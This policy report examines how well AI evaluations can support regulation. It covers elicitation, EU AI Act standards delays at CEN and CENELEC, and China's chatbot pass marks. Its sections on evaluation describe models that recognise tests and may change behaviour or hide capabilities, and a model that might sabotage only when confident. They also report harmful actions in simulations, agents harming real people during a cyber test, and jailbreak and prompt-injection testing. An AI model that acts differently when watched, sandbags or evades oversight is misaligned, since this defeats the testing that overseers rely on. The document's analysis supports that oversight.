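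Hard benchmark questions are expensive because few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty, and conclude that private benchmark makers will invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others. Their labour-market evidence comes from micro1, a platform for expert labour, which benefits if evaluators believe that experts are scarce. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on this evidence. They recommend public money and a protected, regularly renewed pool of questions. The procedures would be public, but the questions would be kept secret because they stop being useful tests once published.

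### Repeating a result

Secret test questions make it harder for outsiders to check a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that in AI safety the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. Researchers who test an ordinary image classifier commonly release the code, the model and the test set. Companies that report how often their models refuse harmful requests typically withhold the prompts. When companies report that outside testers found no dangerous biological help above a threshold, they almost never publish the protocol or their reasons for the threshold.

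The position paper also cites a 2025 index of transparency among AI developers. The average score was 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The paper quotes a passage from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that describes external assessments as limited and non-standardised.

Even when developers cooperate, outsiders cannot check everything. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, for the assessment it published on 1 September 2026. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian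 research institute Simula, found that some of the main results relied on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that outsiders cannot buy. It also noted that such practices are common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort safety claims into three tiers. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If publishing it would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead. If that is not feasible, the researchers could still describe the result, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

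A legislature could apply the third tier to companies, so that a developer could not rely on a test to pass if it refused to show that test even to a vetted laboratory. Much of the reproducibility problem comes from outsiders' lack of access, and a law can grant that access. NHTSA tests cars itself, so it doesn't have to trust a carmaker's account of a crash test. Outsiders' inability to repeat today's results is therefore a weak argument against technical requirements, though it is a good reason not to rely on the companies' published numbers.

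### Elicitation

Even with full access to a model, two laboratories can disagree about what it can do because they differ in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's capabilities. Testers can write better prompts, supply software tools, allow more computing time or train the model further.

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that completes 35 or more of 100 hacking tasks without human help. Laboratory A tests a model with a plain prompt and a short time limit, and the model passes because it completes only 28 tasks. Laboratory B tests the same model with better tools and more computing power, and it fails because it completes 41.

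The standard error of a score p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to 4.5 points for laboratory A and 4.9 for laboratory B. Both used the same tasks, so the 13-point gap comes mostly from the set-up.

More tasks would make each laboratory more certain of its own verdict but would not settle the disagreement, because the statistics only describe how the model performs with a given set-up. With 400 tasks and the same two scores, the standard errors would fall to about 2.2 and 2.5 points. Laboratory A could then report with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 32 per cent, and laboratory B that it was above 36 per cent.

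If the law is meant to stop criminals from using the model, laboratory B's result is more relevant, because a criminal with time and skill could use the same tools, and perhaps better ones. The 41 per cent is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, which is enough to fail it. Laboratory A's 28 per cent is not enough to clear it, but a developer that wants its model to pass has a reason to use laboratory A's method.

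The law could fix the test set-up, as the brake standard fixes the force on the pedal. AISI similarly limited each hacking task to 2.5 million tokens. According to ARY News, the limit helps to compare models but understates what they can achieve. The law could instead fix the effort, for example by requiring a qualified team to spend 500 hours and a set computing budget trying to get the highest score it can. That is closer to how a real attacker would work, but two teams may differ in skill.

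A safety margin would combine the two approaches. If better set-ups typically add 13 points, the limit under the standard set-up should be 22 per cent instead of 35, and the model that scored 28 per cent would fail. The margin would need regular remeasuring, since better tools might later add 20 points. A testing body could do this routinely without a scientific breakthrough, but a number written into a statute would soon be out of date.

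### Models that notice the test

Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

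Compared with other recent Claude models, the model also more often stated a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, so it matters how often the suspicion changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge rated each test transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier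 models.

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. An authority would need that estimate. The 43 per cent could include cases in which the model took extra care because it thought someone was watching, and others in which it took a forbidden action because it thought the victims were imaginary. Nor is it comparable with the 96 per cent, which counts cases where the model merely considered the possibility.

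The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no harmful action. If all the runs count, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 960 runs and would behave well in those whatever its usual habits. Only 40 runs contain information about real use, and the bound rises to

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072,

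or about 7 per cent. This is a worst case, because the model may well behave the same in both situations. But it could also be worse than the calculation suggests, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always voice its awareness.

Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its Claude Haiku 4.5 model because it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025). The model often said that it was in a test. Because the scenarios were variants of only three stories, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised the ones where it did not say so. If a law had required those scenarios, the model might have passed a test that its own developer did not trust.

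A model's awareness of being evaluated also makes improvements hard to explain. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The difference matters to a regulator because only better training would make the model safer in use.

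A failed test is more informative than a passed one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They found that the model's reasons for believing this were often invalid. A law could likewise let a failed test block a release without treating a passed test as proof of safety.

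Testers could also run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one made as realistic as possible. If harmful actions rose from 2 per cent in the obvious version to 6 per cent in the realistic one, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. It would understate the effect if the model recognised both versions as tests. Another limit, which AISI acknowledges in its own alignment tests, is that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

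### From a test score to real harm

Legislators want to prevent deaths and damage, but evaluations measure a model's answers and the tasks it completes. The link between evaluation results and real harm is especially uncertain in biology, where models do well on written tests but building a weapon requires practical laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that connection in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for the practical skills that worry biosecurity experts. One group could use the AI models of the time, while the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

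Only 5.2 per cent of people with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it finished the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial contradicts the idea that a high score on a biology benchmark translates directly into a large advantage for beginners, but it doesn't show that AI gives no help. With about 76 people in each group and such a low success rate, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than tripled the share who finished. If a law had banned models that double a novice's chance of success on a typical task, this trial could not have settled whether a model broke the law, because a doubling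 lies within the plausible range of effects.

The trial also took a summer to run, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A regulator who required a similar trial before every release would have to delay each model by months or rely on results from an older one. The results apply to novices, and a trained biologist might gain either more or less from the same model.

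Without direct evidence of this kind, companies rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 came to the same conclusion by comparing results across a range of evaluations, rather than relying on a single score. It reported that the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

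Companies have also made decisions without resolving the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In effect, these companies followed a rule that a developer must add safeguards unless it can show that the danger is absent. A legislature could adopt such a rule using existing tests, though it would sometimes require safeguards on a harmless model.

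### Acting on imperfect tests

Regulators in other fields often act on imperfect tests. Car safety regulators use crash-test dummies that only roughly resemble a human body. Drug regulators approve some medicines because they lower blood pressure, without waiting to measure how many strokes they prevent. If AI tests had to predict harm perfectly before a law could use them, they would be held to a stricter standard than the tests used for cars and medicines.

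This reply is partly convincing, but those regulators know a good deal about the errors in their tests. Doctors have compared blood pressure with strokes in large numbers of patients, and engineers can compare the forces on a crash-test dummy with injuries in real crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for most of the dangerous abilities of AI models, and the Hong trial shows how much work it takes to collect even one uncertain data point. The reply is therefore stronger for some properties than for others.

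Resistance to prompt injection is one of the more testable properties of language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email that it will read. A tester can plant such an instruction and check whether the agent carries it out, for example by sending a file to the wrong address. That action is the harm the rule would aim to prevent, so the test measures the harm almost directly. Gray Swan, an outside company, runs a benchmark for prompt injection, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result on it so far. New attacks will appear, so the authority would have to keep updating its set of test attacks.

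Testers can measure how much work it takes to bypass a model's safeguards against misuse. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still bypass every system it tested, so a rule requiring perfect safeguards would ban them all, while one requiring ten hours of resistance would not.

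Such a rule would be unreliable if it depended on a single team. Suppose teams need ten hours on average to break a system and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. One team would fail to break it within ten hours about 37 per cent of the time. If five teams worked independently and the system had to withstand all of them, it would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The rule would also have to specify the teams' skill and tools, because attackers with capable AI assistants may need fewer hours than people working without them.

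The properties discussed so far differ widely in how close they are to a usable test.

| Property | Could two laboratories agree? | Does it matter if the model notices the test? | Usable for a pass or fail decision now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a narrow task, such as reading scans | Yes, with the same fresh data | Hardly | Yes, once someone sets the tolerable error |
| Controls on copying model weights | Largely, for the routes they try | No | Yes |
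| Resistance to prompt injection | Roughly, with the same attacks and tools | Sometimes | Yes, for a minimum level against known kinds of attack |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Only with teams of similar skill | Sometimes | Possibly, as hours of expert effort |
| Absence of a dangerous ability | Often not, because of elicitation | Yes, if the model hides what it can do | For failing a model, but rarely for clearing it |
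| Absence of harmful tendencies | Often not | Yes | For failing a model only |

The lower rows cover most of what legislators feared when they wrote SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Tests are strongest for ordinary products and specific controls, and weakest for deciding whether a very capable model could contribute to a catastrophe. For the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as medical software, the science of testing is a smaller obstacle.

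### Government work on measurement

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out AISI's plans to develop best practice with companies and other institutes. The results could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. It has released part of its testing software as open source, and in May 2026 it agreed to collaborate with Australia's institute on best practices in evaluation. Shared software makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test in the same way, but it doesn't set a passing score.

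AISI also depends on developers for access. eWeek reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. An authority could not enforce a limit on a company that decided which of its models the authority may examine.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on similar questions outside it. The second figure is usually the relevant one for a legal rule, but it is less certain because the benchmark is only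 a sample. Both documents help testers measure and report more carefully, but neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

Making tests realistic has also proved dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. The tighter controls protect outsiders, but they may make the test less like a real attack and easier for a model to recognise.

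## Why have the standards bodies been slow?

CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies the European Commission asked to write the AI Act's harmonised standards, have missed two deadlines and will miss a third for some of the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. By early December 2026 it had finished the standard for one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, quality management. That standard covers how a company organises its work rather than how well its AI systems perform.

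A lack of test methods may explain why the committee is late with standards for accuracy and robustness. But it is also late with subjects such as logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, which requires no new science.

### The timetable

The Commission first requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. The European Parliament says they were due in April 2025 and that an amended request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August.

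| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| July 2024 | The final AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
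| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| May 2026 | The cybersecurity draft goes to public enquiry |
| August 2026 | New projects on accuracy and robustness begin |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the quality management standard |

The August 2025 deadline was hardly realistic. It gave the committee two more months, and even the first draft it would complete, on quality management, had still not gone to public enquiry by mid-October.

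That month the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two departures from normal practice. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well enough at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

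The new target date is less than four weeks away. Based on the European Parliament's October update and DIN's project pages, the status of the ten subjects is as follows.

| Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published as EN 18286:2026 and cited in the Official Journal |
| Cybersecurity | Draft (prEN 18282) sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | Draft (prEN 18229-2) listed for January 2027 |
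| Accuracy | New project since August 2026, no draft listed |
| Robustness | New project since August 2026, no draft listed |
| Risk management | In development |
| Data quality | In development |
| Logging | In development |
| Human oversight | In development |
| Conformity assessment | In development |

CEN and CENELEC will miss the target for at least three subjects. Two of them, accuracy and robustness, once shared the number prEN 18229-2, which the transparency draft now uses. The cybersecurity standard could still come close to the target if national bodies approved the draft and the formal vote is skipped.

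Published accounts disagree about when EN 18286 came out. The European Parliament gives October 2026, while *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on the German data-protection site Dr. Datenschutz, says it was the summer. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The standards bodies seem to have published the text in the summer, and the Parliament's researchers seem to have used the month of the citation.

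The difference matters to companies because only citation in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows EN 18286 can now rely on that presumption for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system, but not for Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers also do not urgently need the presumption, since the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

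### Where the time went

A European standard goes through drafting and then a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body. It then normally needs a formal vote by the national bodies and ratification by CEN and CENELEC before the Commission assesses it.

For the two standards that have got furthest, the dates show which of these stages took longest.

| Stage | Quality management | Cybersecurity |
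|---|---|---|
| Request to public enquiry | About 30 months | 36 months |
| Public enquiry to publication | Less than a year | Over 6 months so far |
| Publication to citation | At most about 4 months | Not reached |

Drafting took most of the time. The enquiry on quality management opened about half a year after the original deadline for the finished standard, so the committee had missed that deadline before the later stages began. For accuracy and robustness, drafting has formally started again more than three years after the request.

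In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft standard. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A badly worded test can be fixed late in the process, but a committee has to decide first which document covers what. The later split of accuracy and robustness into separate projects suggests that questions of structure were still open in the summer of 2026.

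This review was meant to prevent the delays seen in other fields, where the Commission used to rely on outside consultants to assess standards and commonly rejected finished texts or sent them back for revision. For AI it uses its own staff. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and point out faults but cannot vote.

The officials work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show in an objectively verifiable way whether a product meets the legal requirements. The 6th Circuit set much the same requirements for crash-test dummies in 1972.

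Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality management standard cannot satisfy that literally, because its subject is the company. The Commission still cited EN 18286, presumably because Article 17 regulates how the company works. That reason does not apply to a robustness standard. A robustness standard that leaves the tests to each provider may fail the item on reproducible tests, and one that prescribes tests needs tests that work for hiring tools as well as heart monitors.

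### A request that preceded the law

The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, 14 months before the AI Act reached its final form. According to the amended version of the request, the original covered the key technical areas of the Commission's legislative proposal. JTC 21 was drafting the standards while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law, and it had the published text for only the last nine months before the April 2025 deadline.

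The Commission was then slow to bring the request into line with the law. Its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) is dated 14 January 2025, six months after the Act's publication, and the final version followed in June, after the first deadline had passed.

Writing standards before the law is final lets the work start earlier, but the committee may have to redo some of it. Although outsiders cannot tell how much JTC 21 had to rewrite without seeing the drafts, the changes in the law probably account for a good part of the delay in 2025. They explain much less of what happened afterwards, because the new projects on accuracy and robustness began more than two years after the Act's publication, and its demand for an "appropriate level" of both had not changed in the meantime.

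### Standards written for a different purpose

European committees can save years by adopting an existing international standard. For quality management, JTC 21's apparent candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing the use and development of AI within organisations. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

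ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects a few applicants from a small minority group. This may be a minor risk to the bank's own objectives, since it loses little business. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts regardless of how much money the bank loses. A company could therefore run an excellent management system based on ISO's definition and still pay too little attention to the people the law protects.

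Fundamental rights were an even less familiar subject for engineers. On 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on the subject. Equality bodies and organisations representing consumers, workers and children took part much more than for other product-safety laws.

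An engineer can test whether a machine guard withstands a certain force, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on which groups of applicants are compared and which differences the law allows. Engineers have no special authority on either point. The committee therefore needed lawyers and social scientists who could write testable requirements, and engineers willing to let them. The need for both groups is a plausible cause of delay for the drafts on risk management and data. It explains less of the delay in cybersecurity, where attackers use much the same methods whoever the victim is.

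### Many members, few drafters

The blogger adamleonsmith wrote in 2025 that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Its members struggled to agree on key topics, and the work went more slowly than even people used to standardisation had expected. He also blamed the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start.

A committee can have many members and still have too few people to draft the standards. Taking part takes time and money, which experts or their organisations have to provide. The European Commission reports that groups representing the public interest struggle with the length of the process, the cost of participation and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. It pays the four officially recognised groups a total of about €4.2 million a year, of which the trade unions' share is €366,000.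 This money has to cover work on standards of every kind, from toys to building materials.

The emergency measures also suggest that the main difficulty was writing the drafts or agreeing on what they should say. CEN and CENELEC gave the six most delayed drafts to a smaller number of the experts already involved, rather than recruiting new ones. That makes sense if a few members were already doing most of the writing, or if the larger groups could not agree on a text. It would do little for a draft that was late because nobody knew how to test the property it covered.

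The two explanations can be hard to separate. Suppose a working group spends six months arguing about whether a robustness standard should contain a minimum pass rate. The minutes would record a failure to reach consensus. But the members might be arguing because there is no good evidence for any pass rate, in which case a better test could end the argument.

### How far the science explains the delay

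adamleonsmith, who followed the work, supports the technical explanation, listing among the causes of the delay that the EU wants standards in areas where there is "no existing state of the art" and that international standards do not cover some elements of the Act. Standards committees are good at choosing between methods that laboratories already use, but they don't have the budget or staff to invent a test for hidden backdoors in a language model.

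The order in which the standards have appeared partly fits this explanation. Quality management came first, and an assessor can check most of it by reading documents and interviewing staff. Cybersecurity is at an intermediate stage. Robustness, which has the weakest tests, is among the last.

But the maturity of the science does not explain the order of the other standards. Accuracy is one of the easiest properties in machine learning to measure, even though nobody has settled how many errors to accept. On that explanation, the accuracy standard should have come before the one on cybersecurity, which has to deal with poisoned data and adaptive attackers. Instead, the cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry three months before the new accuracy project started. The logging standard should also have been among the first, but it was still in development in October.

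Starting with management also follows ordinary practice, since standards bodies often write a general framework first and add detailed requirements for particular products later. They are doing this for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, such as routers, browsers and smart locks. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard came out on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. Requirements for individual types of product will follow, and more than 30 standards are in the making.

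Engineers have secured routers and operating systems for decades and have established methods for testing them. Even so, CEN and CENELEC took 21 months from the Commission's request in February 2025 to publish a general framework, and they have yet to publish most of the detailed standards. A company that sells password managers can't yet find out exactly what its product must do, and a company that sells AI hiring tools is in a similar position.

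Once the law was settled, the AI committee was only slightly slower with its first standard than the committees working on ordinary product security. EN 18286, the AI quality management standard, was published about two years after the final AI Act, compared with 21 months from request to publication for product security. Measured from the Commission's request, EN 18286 took a little over three years, but that request came before the AI Act was final, while the Cyber Resilience Act was already law when the Commission requested standards for it.

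Standards for other products have also been late. adamleonsmith notes that no harmonised standard existed for certain cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive check by an outside body. Standards for medical devices and machinery have been delayed too, and the revision of the European cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade, even though cement is an old technology.

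These examples show that the European system is often late even when engineers know what to test, but not how late the AI standards would have been with better science. Judging by the dates, slow procedures and a late law probably delayed all ten subjects, and immature science further delayed robustness and parts of cybersecurity. Immature science may also affect what the standards for those two require, since a committee can meet a deadline by leaving the hard choices to the provider.

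### The formal vote

Normally, national bodies comment on a draft standard at the public enquiry, the committee revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on the result. Under the October 2025 measures, a draft approved at the enquiry can go straight to publication. CEN-CENELEC says the committee will then address the comments in the next version, which it will start immediately after publication.

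This can weaken the enquiry considerably. Suppose a consumer group reads the draft on cybersecurity and points out that a provider could pass by testing only against attacks from two years ago. If the draft has enough support, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without fixing this gap. The Commission may then cite it, and providers can claim the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaces it. National bodies that see the problem can vote against the draft at the enquiry, but they have to reject the whole text to be sure of changing one clause.

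CEN and CENELEC defend the measure as an exceptional, temporary compromise between speed and inclusiveness. They made the decision in consultation with the recognised public-interest groups. The drafting group must send each text to the ordinary working group for final comments before the enquiry, so committee members have a chance to correct it.

Members of the public have no such chance. In response to complaints about secrecy, the European Commission pointed out to the Ombudsman that any stakeholder can review a draft and comment at the enquiry stage. That assurance is weaker if the comments can only influence the second edition.

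Skipping the vote also saves time only after drafting, which took about 30 months for quality management and 36 for cybersecurity. The larger savings would have to come from the small drafting group. The case for the measure is stronger for a subject like logging, where companies need a standard to work with and a flawed first edition would do limited harm. For robustness, an early standard with a weak test could be worse than none, because it would shift the burden of proof to the authorities.

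### Industry influence and secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominate the drafting of rules with legal force and that the public cannot see who takes part or what they say. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These would make minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations public, and require consultants to name their clients.

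The European Commission answered the charge of dominance by citing a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not disprove the charge, because an independent consultant may work for a technology company. The complainant therefore wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission cannot check who those clients are, because it has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The share of experts from each group is also weak evidence of who writes the text.

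Small companies have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents them, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. That group produced the only finished standard. The Commission also argues that industry has to play a central part, because its engineers have the necessary knowledge and its companies will be the main users of the standards.

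That argument is sound on participation, but it does not justify keeping the participants' employers secret. The Commission objected that its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude every company that sells AI systems. JTC 21 could publish affiliations without adopting that rule. The Commission's only comment on publication itself was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Both bodies own the copyright in their standards, which their national members sell, so free drafts might reduce their income, but a list of employers probably would not.

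CEN and CENELEC have strict confidentiality rules. Under their regulations, working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work. The code of conduct requires experts to get consent before revealing other participants' identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade unions publish to open up the process, has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of a draft.

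The legal argument centres on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards with legal effects. The Commission concludes that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them, but not the preceding drafts, minutes or agendas. On that reasoning, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October 2026, whether or not it is behind a paywall, while the cybersecurity draft remains a commercial document.

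The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

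The European Ombudsman largely cleared the Commission in her decision of 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to comply, and the Commission had already said in its February reply that the standards bodies' organisation and procedures were their own internal affairs.

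The complaint was about the legitimacy of the process and did not accuse companies of delaying the standards. Companies would have had reasons both to delay them and to finish them. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, and the postponement saved companies money. But once the rules apply, a provider is safer with an agreed standard than without one. The minutes might show whether anyone stalled a particular draft, but they are confidential for now.

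### No request for general-purpose models

None of this work covers the models that worry legislators most, which are general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, so the lack of them is not due to delay by the standards bodies.

The Commission instead directs developers to the voluntary Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, so developers may still have to show that they comply with the Act.

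The choice has some merit. A standard written in 2023 would have missed much of what testers have since learned about elicitation and about models that recognise when they are being tested, and a code is easier to revise. But if the EU later decides it wants a standard, it will have to wait a long time. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared a little over three years after the Commission requested it. At the same pace, a request sent in January 2027 would produce its first standard in early 2030.

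## What happens when regulators set numbers before the science is settled?

China set pass marks for chatbots before the science of AI testing had matured. The EU and the United States also set early thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, but only to decide which developers a rule covers.

The Chinese figures come from two documents. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in February 2024. A national standard with much the same content, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

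### The Chinese pass marks

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, badly wrong answers and useless ones, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The provider writes banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and counts the acceptable results. It also checks samples of its training data.

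| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
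| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main question bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. Providers are supposed to update the question banks every month. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The harmless questions have to include some on China's political system, history and heroes.

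The numbers became formally less binding as the document gained status. TC260-003 required the pass marks but only recommended the bank sizes. The main text of the 2025 standard keeps only one figure from the table, the 90 per cent, and the rest are in an appendix marked "for reference".

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The binding rules, the Interim Measures of July 2023, require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to assess their security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260-003 added details, including that providers should submit an assessment report when they file. If they do the assessment themselves, three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

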